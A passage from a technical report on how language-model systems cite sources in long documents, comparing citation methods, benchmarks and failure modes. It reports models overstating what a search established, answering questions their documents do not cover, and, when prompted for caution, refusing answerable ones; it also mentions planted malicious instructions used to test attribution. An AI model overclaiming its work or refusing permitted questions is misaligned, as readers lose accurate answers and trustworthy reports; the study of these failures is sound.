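Image resolution also mattered. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels per page for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer grade fell from 72.3 to 66.8 and its joint score fell from 22.5 to 11.8. Most open models received reduced images, which may explain part of their deficit, but not the result for Qwen3.6-Plus, which received pages at the same resolution as GPT-5.4.

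Liu and colleagues tested the role of coordinates directly, using six open models and the 719 questions they could verify. In one condition, the models received the original prompt and gave rectangles as citations. In the other, they quoted their evidence word for word, and a search program matched each quote to one of MinerU's units, whose rectangle became the citation. The models matched at most 8.1% of the crucial elements with coordinates, compared with 25.9–46.9% with quotes. The share of correct answers that lacked adequate evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%.

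The results for Qwen3.5-27B show roughly how much each cause contributes. The model matched 7.8% of the crucial elements with its own rectangles. Moving each rectangle to the unit it overlapped most on the same page raised this to 22.9%, and having the model quote the evidence instead raised it to 44.5%. No choice of units could have matched more than 88.2%, because MinerU had no matching unit for the rest. Switching to quotes therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the model's own rectangles and this maximum. Across the models in the study, most of the remaining gap was evidence that they never quoted.

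The search program accounts for part of this result, however. Given only the question, it found 25.8% of the crucial elements for Qwen3.5-27B. For Gemma 3 12B it found 29.1%, almost as many as the 29.9% it found with that model's quotes. It also returned a unit for every quote, even an invented one, so a reader who clicked an invented quote would land on a plausible paragraph. A system that uses this method should reject weak matches.

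Other experiments suggest that both causes are real. In *DocAttriBench*, De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) tested models on single pages, where citing the wrong page is impossible, and even the largest rarely located more than 35% of the evidence correctly. Training on examples with marked regions raised the scores of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by more than 20 points, so models can learn this skill. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding 2 to 32 irrelevant pages to CiteVQA questions made a small open model cite irrelevant pages more often and answer less accurately.

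Nobody seems to have run the comparison with quotes on GPT-5.4 or the Gemini models. GPT-5.4 cited 83.4% of the crucial pages but matched only 31.0% of the crucial elements, so most of its failures came after it had found the page. Qwen3.6-Plus cited only half of the crucial pages, so many of its failures came in finding the page.

### Newer models

CiteVQA tested models that are now several generations old, and scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 do not appear to be public. Results on related tasks suggest that current models would be better than GPT-5.4 at both finding evidence and giving coordinates.

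Sourati and colleagues tested models with only the right pages and with the whole PDF. When the models had to find the pages themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 18 points, GPT-6 Astra's by fewer than 5 and Claude Opus 5.5's by fewer than 3. The researchers scored only the answers, so a model could have found the right page and still cited another.

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.6 out of 100 in *GroundingPI* (2026) at outlining regions of document pages with coordinates, by the same overlap standard as CiteVQA. It scored 34.9 when the overlap had to reach 95%, but a reader who clicks a citation will hardly notice if the outline is slightly off. RISE, a research support group at the University of Basel, has models draw rectangles around advertisements in old magazines. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 96.8, while two recent runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 64.4 and 82.5. Both tests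 specify the kind of region to find, but citing a source also requires the model to pick out the paragraph that supports the claim.

Anyone who changes models should also check which coordinate format the new model uses. According to the prompts in *BOP-Refer* (2026), GPT and Claude models give positions in pixels with x first, while Gemini uses a scale from 0 to 1,000 with y first. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best joint score on CiteVQA but scored 0.2 out of 100 in *PointerBench* (2026), a test of pointing at items on a computer screen. The low score is probably because the *PointerBench* table uses raw outputs from newly tested Gemini models without converting their coordinates.

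## Producing the citations

Once a parser has given every passage an address, the system has to connect each claim to the right passage. The model can do this while it writes, either by adding markers to its answer or by copying source text before it makes a claim. Alternatively, a separate step can search for passages after the answer is finished, or calculate which passages influenced the model. These methods guarantee different things, but none guarantees that a passage supports the claim.

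### Writing markers while answering

The simplest method is to ask for citations in the prompt. Software splits the document into sentences and numbers each one. The model receives the numbered document, the question and an example of a cited answer. After each claim it writes, it adds a sentence number or a range such as [22-23]. Software then turns each number into a link.

If clause 7.2(b) is unit 1231, the model might write, "The cap rises to 4.00 after a Material Acquisition [1231]." The software fetches the clause from the document, so the reader sees its exact wording. The model can still cite the wrong unit, invent a number or omit the citation. Software can catch invented numbers and flag uncited sentences, but it has no simple way to check whether the model cited the right unit.

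Small models often fail at this task. Zhang and colleagues scored models on long documents by citation F1, which combines citation precision and recall into one number out of 100. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 65.6 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.7. The small open models often failed to follow the required format or find evidence for a claim.

Having to cite can also make answers worse. GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it had to add citations, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 60.2 to 52.1. Newer models seem to lose less. In *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous paper from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 1.5 points on the same test and Qwen3-8B gained 0.9.

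### Training a model to cite

A developer with access to a model's weights can train it to write better markers, but this takes thousands of answers with good citations, and people are slow to produce them. Zhang and colleagues had GLM-4 produce them instead:

1. GLM-4 reads a long document, writes a question about it and answers the question without citations.
2. A search uses each sentence of the answer to find relevant blocks of 128 tokens, about 40 in all, and GLM-4 cites the blocks that support each statement.
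3. GLM-4 reads each cited block with its neighbours and picks out the supporting sentences.
4. Software discards the example if fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation, because the answer may come from the model's memory.

This procedure produced 44,600 examples from 50,000 documents. Zhang and colleagues used them to train two small open models, each in 18 hours on 32 processors. Llama 3.1 8B's citation score rose from 19.7 to 72.0, higher than GPT-4o's score and the 65.8 that GLM-4 got using the procedure itself. Its answers also scored higher for correctness than those of a model trained on the same questions and answers without the citations (71.7 against 67.6). When Zhang and colleagues compared answers by hand, those from the model trained to cite contained less invented information and drew more evenly on the whole document.

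The form of the training examples also mattered. Zhang and colleagues tried examples whose citations came from individually retrieved sentences. GLM-4 had scored nearly as well using that method, but a model trained on its output scored only 50.1 on one part of the benchmark, against 63.6 with the usual examples. They attribute the gap to scattered citations such as [3][7][15], which are harder to learn than a continuous range.

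### SelfCite's reward

Training on examples shows a model what good citations look like but doesn't tell it which of its own citations are better. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, get this feedback from the model itself. A good citation should be necessary, so that the model becomes less likely to write the claim when the cited sentences are missing. It should also be sufficient, so that the model remains likely to write the claim when it sees only those sentences. Adding the two measures gives a simple formula:

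reward = log P(claim | cited sentences only) − log P(claim | document without the cited sentences)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the exact words of the claim. The question and the earlier part of the answer stay in the input both times.

For example, when the model has the whole loan agreement, it might give a probability of 0.60 to claim C, "A $40 million purchase is not a Material Acquisition." All the probabilities in this example are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

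| Cited text | P with only the cited text | P with the rest of the agreement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.30 |
| Clause 7.2(b) | 0.06 | 0.58 | −2.27 |
| Both clauses | 0.55 | 0.04 | 2.62 |
| The whole agreement | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 |

Clause 1.1 gets a high reward because it contains the $50 million threshold. Removing it cuts the claim's probability from 0.60 to 0.05, which contributes log(0.60/0.05) = 2.48. Showing it alone lowers the probability slightly, to 0.50, which contributes log(0.50/0.60) = −0.18. The reward is the sum, 2.30. Clause 7.2(b) gets a negative reward because removing it barely lowers the claim's probability, and the claim is very unlikely when the clause is shown alone.

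The last two rows show that citing the whole agreement earns the highest reward, because irrelevant text is not penalized. Chuang and colleagues therefore reject any citation longer than 384 tokens unless it is a single sentence.

They use the reward in two ways. First, the model writes ten alternative citations for each claim, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. For a summary sentence that drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306 of a government report, the model first cited 303, 305 and 306. The correct set earned a higher reward, but only by 0.578 to 0.547. Second, they train the model to prefer the highest-reward citations to its original ones, so that it no longer has to write ten. In their own run, Zhang and colleagues' trained Llama model scored 73.8. Choosing among ten citations raised the score to 77.5, training raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1.

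In training, the winning citations tended to be longer, so the model learned to cite more instead of citing better. Its score on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the losing citation until it was as long as the winning one, and the score rose to 71.5.

A high reward means that the model's output depends on the cited text, but the text may not support the output. If the model wrongly concludes from clause 7.2(b) that any acquisition raises the cap, removing the clause will make that conclusion less likely, so the clause can earn a high reward.

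### Copying the source first

*Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReClaim, a method in which the model copies a reference from the source, then writes a claim based on it, and repeats these two steps until the answer is complete.

Xia and colleagues use software to make sure that the model copies the source exactly. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a list of possible next tokens. While the model is writing a reference, the software removes every token that doesn't continue some stretch of the source. To find the allowed tokens quickly, it stores the source as a tree in which every path spells out source text. Once the model has copied "For the four quarters after a Material Acquisition, the cap is", it can continue only with "4.00", so it can't misquote the cap as 4.50.

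The restriction doesn't apply to the claim, so the model could copy clause 7.2(b) perfectly and still write that a $40 million purchase raises the cap. Verifying that a quotation appears in the document doesn't prove that it supports the claim. Xia and colleagues report 90% citation accuracy, so some citations were still wrong. *Guidance*, a 2026 paper, describes a method that also controls the rest of the answer, using a pool of facts taken from the documents to correct the model's output as it is generated.

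Software can also check any model's quotes after the model has written them. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a system that first looks for a source sentence identical to the quote. If there is none, the system looks for source sentences that contain the quote or are contained in it, and takes the longest match.

A quote can pass such a check and still mislead. "The Borrower's debt must not exceed 3.50 times its earnings" appears word for word in clause 7.2(a), but it omits the clause's opening words, "Except as clause 7.2(b) provides". This is another reason to show the whole clause around the quote.

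Copying also works less well for claims that must be inferred from the text. No sentence in the agreement states that a $40 million purchase is not a Material Acquisition, so the model can only copy the definition and reason from it. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues ask models for citations that distinguish quoting from reasoning.

### Anthropic's Citations feature

Some commercial systems have the model point to a passage and software supply the quoted text. Anthropic's documentation page *Citations* describes such a feature, which works with all active Claude models. A developer sends one or more documents and turns citations on for all of them. Software extracts the text and splits it into sentences. Claude then answers and writes its citations in an internal format, which the software converts into the cited text and its location. The developer receives the answer in pieces, each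 with a list of the passages cited for it. The developer isn't charged for the cited text as output, though the feature slightly increases the input.

The location is a range of characters for plain text and a range of pages for a PDF. A citation to clause 7.2(b) in a PDF would contain the clause's words and the page number, 112, and the developer would have to search the page for those words to highlight them. Developers can also divide the document into blocks themselves. The location is then a block number, and Claude cannot cite a passage smaller than a block. If each block is a unit from the parser, the developer can use its number to look up the stored rectangle directly.

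The numbering can cause errors because characters and blocks start at 0, pages start at 1, and every range ends one past the last item cited. A citation to page 112 alone, for example, has 112 as its start and 113 as its end.

The feature can't cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text. Prompting for only JSON, a format for structured data, may produce few citations or none. Anthropic advises developers who use Claude to extract a list of values to check that each value has a citation, because the interface doesn't guarantee it. In May 2026, Anthropic still promised in its documentation that citations would "contain valid pointers" to the documents. It has since removed that promise, so developers should check the pointers too.

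Chuang and colleagues tested the feature with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025. It scored 81.3 on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the best result in Chuang's study. But it didn't split Chinese text properly, and it cited passages of about 800 tokens until Chuang and colleagues divided the text themselves.

### Matching a finished answer to passages

A post-hoc citation is one found after the answer has been written. The model first answers without citing anything. Software then splits the answer into sentences or claims and searches the document for passages that resemble each one in wording or meaning. It can attach the best match directly or have a language model choose among several candidates.

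Adding citations this way leaves the answer unchanged and works on text from any model or person. The passages are real because they come from the document. But a passage can resemble a claim without supporting it. "A $40 million purchase is a Material Acquisition" and "A $40 million purchase is not a Material Acquisition" differ by one word, so a search will probably return the same clauses for both. The search also needs to reject weak matches. And since the system looks for a passage only after the model makes the claim, the citation is no evidence that the model relied on the passage.

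Zhang and colleagues tested whether GLM-4 should cite sentences while answering or find them afterwards. When it cited while answering from the whole document, it kept 95% of the correctness it had without citing. When it searched the whole document for evidence afterwards, it kept all of the correctness, but its citation score fell from 65.4 to 57.3. The training procedure recovered the lost citation score by searching for blocks and then sentences.

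In that comparison, the method that produced the best citations also produced the worst answers. When GLM-4 saw only sentences retrieved for the question, its citation score was 79.1, but it kept only 79% of its correctness. On summaries of government reports, its citation score was 91.1, but its correctness fell by more than half. A model given only a short list of sentences can easily cite them accurately but has difficulty writing a complete summary. A buyer who compares products by citation scores alone could therefore pick the one with the worst answers.

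### Removing text to see what changes

The methods so far can attach a passage that the model never used. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead estimate which parts of the source led the model to write a claim:

1. Software splits the source into sentences and removes a random selection, about half of them on average.
2. The model receives what is left, and the software records the probability it now gives to the original claim.
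3. The software repeats this with 32 to 256 different random selections.
4. It fits a formula that predicts the claim's probability (as log-odds) by adding up a weight for each sentence present. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, since a claim usually depends on only a few sentences.

The sentences with the largest weights become the citations. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to show that two of 98 sentences accounted for most of the effect.

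Random removal can detect evidence that the document repeats, which removing one sentence at a time can miss. If the loan agreement also states the 3.50 cap in a schedule, deleting either copy alone changes little because the model can use the other. Both copies are missing in about a quarter of random selections, which reveals that the answer depends on having at least one of them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how far the claim's probability fell. Their method did at least as well as removing one sentence at a time, measuring similarity, or using the model's internals. They also planted malicious instructions in documents to change the model's answer, and the method ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

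The results can help find mistakes. If the system tells the finance director that debt may reach 3.8 times earnings, ContextCite would probably point to clause 7.2(b), which misled the model. Anyone who knows the definition could see what went wrong. If the model answered from memory, no sentence should get much weight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that a model was better at judging whether its answer was correct when it had only the most influential sentences than when it had the whole source.

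The main drawback is the amount of computation. For an agreement of 100,000 tokens, 32 runs process about 1.6 million tokens and 256 runs about 12.8 million. The formula also assumes that the effects of sentences add up, which may not hold when a claim needs two clauses together, as the finance director's answer does. And the system needs the probability of a given text, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

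### Reading the model's attention

Another approach needs less computation because it uses numbers the model already calculates. As a language model writes each token, it assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much each one contributes to the next step. A model has many sets of these weights, called heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried averaging all of them. The average worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama 3 8B but poorly for another small model, Phi-3-mini, so they considered it unreliable.

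*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that learns how much weight to give each attention head when predicting the effect of removing a source. It performs about as well as methods that need much more computation.

The system in *Reading Citations from Attention* takes its citations from a single attention head. It uses 200 sample documents to find the head that most often attends to the source sentence that matches the meaning of what the model is writing. The model then answers new questions normally, and software adds up that head's attention to each source sentence. The software cites the sentences with the most attention if the attention is concentrated, and cites nothing if it is spread out. The citations don't change the model's answer. Averaging the ten best heads instead made the citations slightly worse.

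Three papers that used the same benchmark and the same model judge allow a rough comparison of methods on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method with Llama 3.1 8B | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Markers, from a prompt | 19.7 |
| Removing sentences, 32 runs | 64.3 |
| Post-hoc search by similarity of meaning | 68.0 |
| Removing sentences, 256 runs | 68.9 |
| Markers, after training on GLM-4's examples | 72.0 |
| Markers, after further training and selection with SelfCite's reward | 79.1 |
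| Attention of one head | 83.5 |

A small model clearly does much better with any of these methods than with a prompt alone. How the methods rank against each other is less certain because the answers differed between them. The attention result especially needs independent replication, since the paper's limitations section describes a different study, about merging fine-tuned models. The score for the attention result measures whether the cited sentences support the claims, so it doesn't show that the model relied on them.

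### The right document and the right words

In June 2026, Yeginbergen and colleagues compared three ways of producing quotes using FullCite, a system that puts a document number and a word-for-word quote after each claim. In the prompted version, the model only receives instructions to use this format. In the constrained version, software restricts which token the model can produce next, as in ReClaim, and also enforces the order of claim, document number and quote. In the version they call post-hoc, the model writes the quotes with its answer, and software replaces each inexact quote with the most similar text in the cited document, provided that at least 70% of the distinct words in the two texts combined appear in both.

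This repair is more forgiving than a constraint. One model quoted "culturally responsive" learning where the passage had "responsible". The software still found the right passage, while the constrained version would have rejected the quote at that word. But the repair can hide a serious mistake. If a model quoted clause 7.2(b) with an incorrect cap of 4.50, 12 of 14 distinct words would still match. The software would show the correct clause, and only a careful reader would notice that the claim beside it had the wrong number.

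The table gives two scores out of 100 for each combination. The score before the slash measures how well the cited documents match the correct ones, and the score after it does the same for the quoted words. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, BioASQ has biomedical ones, and ExpertQA has questions from 32 fields.

| Method | Model | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Qwen3-8B | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
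| Prompted | Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 / 12.4 | 36.6 / 28.8 | 42.2 / 16.0 |
| Post-hoc | Qwen3-8B | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |
| Post-hoc | Gemma 3 12B | 53.2 / 41.8 | 43.4 / 20.9 | 44.2 / 30.1 |
| Constrained | Qwen3-8B | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
| Constrained | Gemma 3 12B | 39.4 / 30.0 | 38.9 / 20.8 | 56.1 / 27.3 |

The document score was higher than the quote score in all 18 combinations. The average gap was 27 points for prompting, 23 for constrained writing and 20 for post-hoc repair. Both stricter methods improved the quotes in five of the six pairings of model and dataset, but Gemma on BioASQ did best with a prompt alone.

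Yeginbergen and colleagues also ran a true post-hoc search, which looked for evidence after Gemma had finished its answer. It had the best quote score on ASQA, 75.1, but scored only 16.8 on BioASQ. ReClaim had the best quote score on BioASQ with Qwen, 44.0, but scored only 10.3 with Gemma. Because scores varied so much by dataset and model, anyone building such a system should test these methods with their own model and documents.

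The quote score measures overlap with an annotated passage, so a citation to a different passage can score low even if that passage supports the claim equally well. When GPT-5.4 judged the citations directly, it gave all three methods high scores for support.

The system refused to answer when a model failed to produce a valid citation after three retries. On ASQA, this happened for 57% of questions with the constrained version and 42% with the post-hoc version, but almost never with prompting. If the scores leave out refused questions, the two stricter methods were tested on an easier set.

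The stricter versions also did worse on yes-or-no questions like the finance director's. On BioASQ, answers scored 81.8 with prompting, 69.5 with post-hoc repair and 63.9 with constrained writing. But the prompted models cited something for only 36% of these questions, compared with over 90% for the stricter versions. Yeginbergen and colleagues think the prompted models did well because they skipped the citations. Whatever the reason, a director choosing between these systems would get either more wrong answers or more answers that are hard to check. Both models tested are small, and the same trade-off may not apply to current frontier models.

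### Choosing a method

A builder who uses a commercial model can usually choose only among markers, checked quotes, a built-in citation feature and post-hoc search. The other methods need more control over the model. Every method needs a separate check of whether the cited text supports the claim.

| Method | Cost | Access required | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers, from a prompt | One answer, with the document numbered | Any model | A valid number opens real text |
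| Markers, after training | Training once, then one answer | Model weights | A valid number opens real text |
| Quotes checked afterwards | One answer and a text search | Any model | A quote that passes an exact check exists in the source |
| Constrained copying | A longer answer, sometimes with retries | Control over each token | Every quote exists in the source |
| Anthropic's Citations | Slightly more input | Claude, through Anthropic or a cloud provider | Software extracts the cited text from the source, but some claims may have no citation |
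| Post-hoc search | A search for each claim, often with another model call | The answer and the source | The answer is unchanged and the passage is real |
| Removing sentences | 32 to 256 extra runs | Probabilities for a given text | The passage is real, and its weight estimates its influence on the model |
| Attention of one head | Calibration once, then one answer | The model's internal attention | The answer is unchanged and the passage is real |

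## Claims that go beyond the source's wording

The further a claim moves from a passage's wording, the harder it is to check whether the passage supports it. A reader can compare a quotation with its source in seconds, but may have to go through a whole contract to confirm that it contains no prepayment fee. The table orders five kinds of claim by how far they are from the source's wording.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the citation must show | What the reader must check |
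|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "For the four quarters after a Material Acquisition, the cap is 4.00 times earnings." | The same words in their original place | Whether the surrounding text changes their meaning |
| Paraphrase | For a year after a Material Acquisition, the limit on debt is four times earnings. | The original wording | Whether both wordings mean the same |
| Shortened statement | The cap rises to 4.00 after a Material Acquisition. | The full passage, including what the claim omits | Whether the omitted words matter for the question |
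| Inference | A $40 million purchase is not a Material Acquisition. | Every passage and outside fact used, and the step that joins them | Whether the premises hold, whether one is missing, and whether the conclusion follows |
| Absence | The agreement contains no prepayment fee. | A record of the search | Whether the search covered every place where a fee could appear |

Worledge and colleagues define the middle of this range by whether the statement and the passage follow from each other. With a paraphrase, each follows from the other. A shortened statement or an inference follows from the passage but leaves out some information, so the passage doesn't follow from it. In the table's example, the missing information is the four-quarter limit, which a director would need when planning a five-year loan but not when planning next quarter's borrowing.

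### What readers gain and lose with freer wording

In 2024, Worledge and colleagues compared seven systems on 480 questions of four kinds: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, two-step questions about facts from Wikipedia, and consumer health questions. Thirty-one crowdworkers rated the answers and judged the citations, and the researchers timed how long each sentence took to check.

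The first system only listed snippets from the sources. The next four used GPT-4 to write an answer made mostly of quotes, then rewrite it as a paraphrase, as a shorter version that could draw conclusions, and as a version that could add information of its own. The sixth used GPT-4 to answer without sources and a separate service to find citations afterwards. The seventh was Google's Gemini app.

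As answers moved further from the source's wording, perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. But in all three comparisons, the system with the freest wording found its citations after writing the answer, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of wording. The 200% figure may also describe something other than the average usefulness rating, such as the share of top ratings, because raters used a scale from 1 to 3 and the average could rise that much only if every rating went from 1 to 3.

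The four versions that GPT-4 wrote from the same quotes allow a fairer comparison. The percentages below come from the study's counts of citation failures.

| Answer | Fully supported sentences (%) | Sentences with no citation (%) | Partly supported sentences (%) | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly quotes | 90 | 7 | 3 | 57 |
| Paraphrase | 89 | 3 | 7 | 60 |
| Shortened, with conclusions | 85 | 3 | 10 | 33 |
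| With added information | 76 | 10 | 12 | 38 |
| Citations found afterwards | 43 | 38 | 12 | 34 |

Full support fell by only 5 points between the quotes and the shortened answers, but the failures became harder to see. Partly supported sentences rose from 3% to 10%, and these are harder to spot than sentences with no citation because they look fine until someone reads all of their sources. Even paraphrasing the quotes without removing anything added more than 40% to the time needed to check each sentence.

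But quotes alone often fail to answer the question. When asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoting system gave each director's nationality but did not answer "no". Just over half of its less useful answers to two-step questions left out the conclusion in this way. The finance director would have the same problem if given only word-for-word copies of clauses 7.2 and 1.1.

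### Inference from several passages

Claim C, that a $40 million purchase is not a Material Acquisition, depends on the threshold in clause 1.1 and the price in the director's question. A good answer states both and compares them: "The price you gave, $40 million, is not above the $50 million threshold (clause 1.1)."

The comparison is trivial, but the director could easily overlook whether the $40 million is a "price" in the clause's sense. If the company also assumes $15 million of the competitor's debt, the price could be $40 million or $55 million, depending on what the agreement means by the word. Writing out the premise gives the director a chance to notice this. Calculated figures are also inferences, made by arithmetic.

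A system can show readers which claims need this kind of check. In *GenProve*, Wei and colleagues train a model to attach a document number, a sentence number and a label to every link between an answer and its sources. The label is "quotation" if the answer copies the source with at most small edits, "compression" if it condenses the source, and "inference" if it states something the source only implies.

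Their dataset, ReFInE, starts from existing questions, documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed links and labels for each answer sentence. Three annotators then screened the results, and three experts checked that the cited sentences supported the answer and that the labels were right. Quotations make up 59% of the links, inferences 25% and compressions 16%. Wei and colleagues count 22,634 instances, but their other statistics imply only about 2,900 separate answers. The source documents average 89 words, so finding the right sentence is far easier than in a contract.

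They trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. It first learned to imitate the annotated answers. It then wrote several answers to each question, and the training favoured those that earned a higher reward than the rest of the group. The reward is a weighted sum of two scores, one for similarity to the reference answer and one for the links:

link score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of the model's links that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference links that the model reproduced. A link is correct only if its document, sentence and label all match those of a reference link. Suppose claim C has one reference link, to clause 1.1, labelled as an inference. A model that cites clauses 1.1 and 7.2(b), both as inferences, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.67. A model that cites only clause 1.1 but labels the link as a compression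 scores 0.

The table gives the link scores out of 100 for the trained model, the same model before training, and three larger ones.

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve (trained Qwen3-8B) | 65.3 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 3.6 |

Training helped with every type, but the trained model still scored less than half as high on inferences as on quotations. Imitation produced nearly all of the improvement in links, raising the overall score from 32.5 to 50.5. The second stage added less than a point, though a model judge rated the resulting answers and links higher as a whole.

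The strict matching makes some models look worse than they are. Human raters gave GPT-5's links 3.17 out of 5, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.23, although GPT-5's overall link score was 17.9 and Gemini's was 42.9. GPT-5 probably chose many acceptable links that differed from the reference. The raters also found that inferences were the weak point, giving the trained model 1.94 for them and every other model 1.26 or less.

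Human experts can also miss unsupported inferences. The paper's example of an inference is the claim that five footballers share the Premier League record with eleven hat-tricks each, but in the sentences cited for it, two of them have eleven, one has nine and two have eight. The label "inference" is therefore a reason to check a claim, even if someone has already approved it.

### Claims that something is absent

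Suppose the director also asks about repaying the loan early, and the system answers, "The agreement contains no prepayment fee." If a clause allows the company to prepay "without premium or penalty", the system can cite it. Without such a clause, no passage supports the answer. A clause that permits prepayment and mentions no fee isn't enough, because a schedule might set one.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, set two conditions for concluding "no" from a failure to find something. The evidence must be complete for some scope, and that scope must include everything the question covers. In their example, the question is whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. An official index of all the titles justifies a "no", but a list of the top 20 search results or a complete index of the main track doesn't, even if all three list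 the same titles.

One study tested three small models on 2,500 pairs of examples that differed only in what the evidence covered. With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly concluded "no" from insufficient evidence in 37% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma 4 12B in 76%. Stating the rule for concluding "no" in the prompt lowered these figures to 27%, 13% and 45%, but Haiku's failures to conclude "no" from complete evidence rose from 12% to 20% of cases. The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source whether it was complete. In those cases, they recognized incomplete sources at most 28% of the time under the four main prompts.

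A builder therefore shouldn't leave this judgement to a model that is given only search results. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "not found": the search returned nothing, a fully inspected record contains nothing, or nothing ever arrived. A system that retrieves ten passages about prepayment can support only the first claim. To support the second, it has to go through the entire agreement. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) describes a design that treats something as absent only after every page has been individually reviewed with a negative result.

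For the prepayment fee, an accurate record might read: "I reviewed all 214 pages of the signed agreement, including the schedules, and found no charge for early repayment. Clause 10.1 mentions a separate fee letter, which is not among the files." The director can see that the claim covers only the agreement and that the company might still owe a fee under the letter.

The record has to come from software that tracks what it searched, and even then its wording can mislead. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examined a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 historical documents. When the assistant's search tool found nothing, the tool reported "Searched the FULL text", although it read only the first million characters of a text. In one transcript, the search term first appeared 72 characters after that limit.

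Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the tool's original output for such searches, then a version that stated the limit. The models claimed more than the search had established in 100% of answers with the original wording and 8% with the new one. The new wording also included instructions on how to treat the result, so disclosing the limit may not explain the whole drop. Three models acting as checkers each judged ten false answers about search coverage. The original wording left out the limit, so the checkers couldn't catch the errors either, and they accepted every answer. They accepted none with the new wording.

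### When documents conflict

Suppose an amendment lowers the ordinary cap to 3.25, and this time the system has it. An answer of 3.50 would still pass a check against clause 7.2(a) alone, so the system also has to look for passages that contradict the answer.

The right response depends on the kind of conflict. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that sorts conflicts into factual, temporal and opinion, and handles each type differently. The amendment creates a temporal conflict with a clear resolution, so the answer can be "The cap is 3.25 (amendment), which replaces 3.50 (clause 7.2(a))." If two schedules signed on the same day gave different caps and no clause determined which one prevails, the system should report both figures with their citations and say that the documents don't resolve the conflict. For a difference of opinion, it should attribute each view to its source.

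When documents disagree, models often take one side without mentioning the other. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) breaks an answer into claims, compares each claim with every document separately, and flags a claim if some documents support it and others contradict it. A claim that acknowledges both sides is generally not flagged, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it.

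On 100 contentious questions with conflicting web pages, they flagged between 51% and 54% of the claims made by GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B. Asking for a balanced answer lowered these rates by less than 2 points, and asking more forcefully raised Qwen3-32B's rate to 56%. The questions are matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, so the rates may not apply to contracts. The results do suggest that adding a line to the prompt won't reliably make smaller models disclose conflicts.

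A document can also conflict with what the model learned in training. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a search engine that told users in 2024 to put glue in pizza sauce, repeating a joke from a forum. The paper argues against always trusting either the document or the model, and proposes answers that state both positions before choosing one. The choice is easier with a loan agreement, because the agreement itself sets the threshold, however unusual the number looks.

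### When documents are silent

A system should decline a question when its documents don't contain the answer, but models still answer a substantial minority of these questions. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, tested 13 models on 614 questions that physicians had written without seeing the reports. The reports contained no answer to 154 of the questions, but the models still answered between 12% and 26% of these. Claude Opus 5 answered 16% of them, and it declined 6% of the questions that did have an answer.

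The strongest models show similar results in general question answering. On a benchmark of short passages, *SAGE-QA* (2026) reports that frontier models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the time when they should have declined, and open models without extra training did so 29% to 51% of the time.

Models with similar overall accuracy can differ in how often they answer questions that the document doesn't cover. In the radiology test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick had almost the same overall score, but Sonnet answered 12% of the unanswerable questions and Maverick answered 23%. A buyer should ask for this rate, and also for how often the model declines questions that the document does answer.

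Making a model more cautious tends to raise both kinds of refusal. When Sinha and McDonald added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt, 12 of the 13 models declined more answerable questions, and three-quarters of the answers they withdrew had been reasonably good. Keeping a model's answer only when enough of the other models also answered worked better. This cut false answers by 4 percentage points with no detectable loss in the overall score, but it requires running several models on every question.

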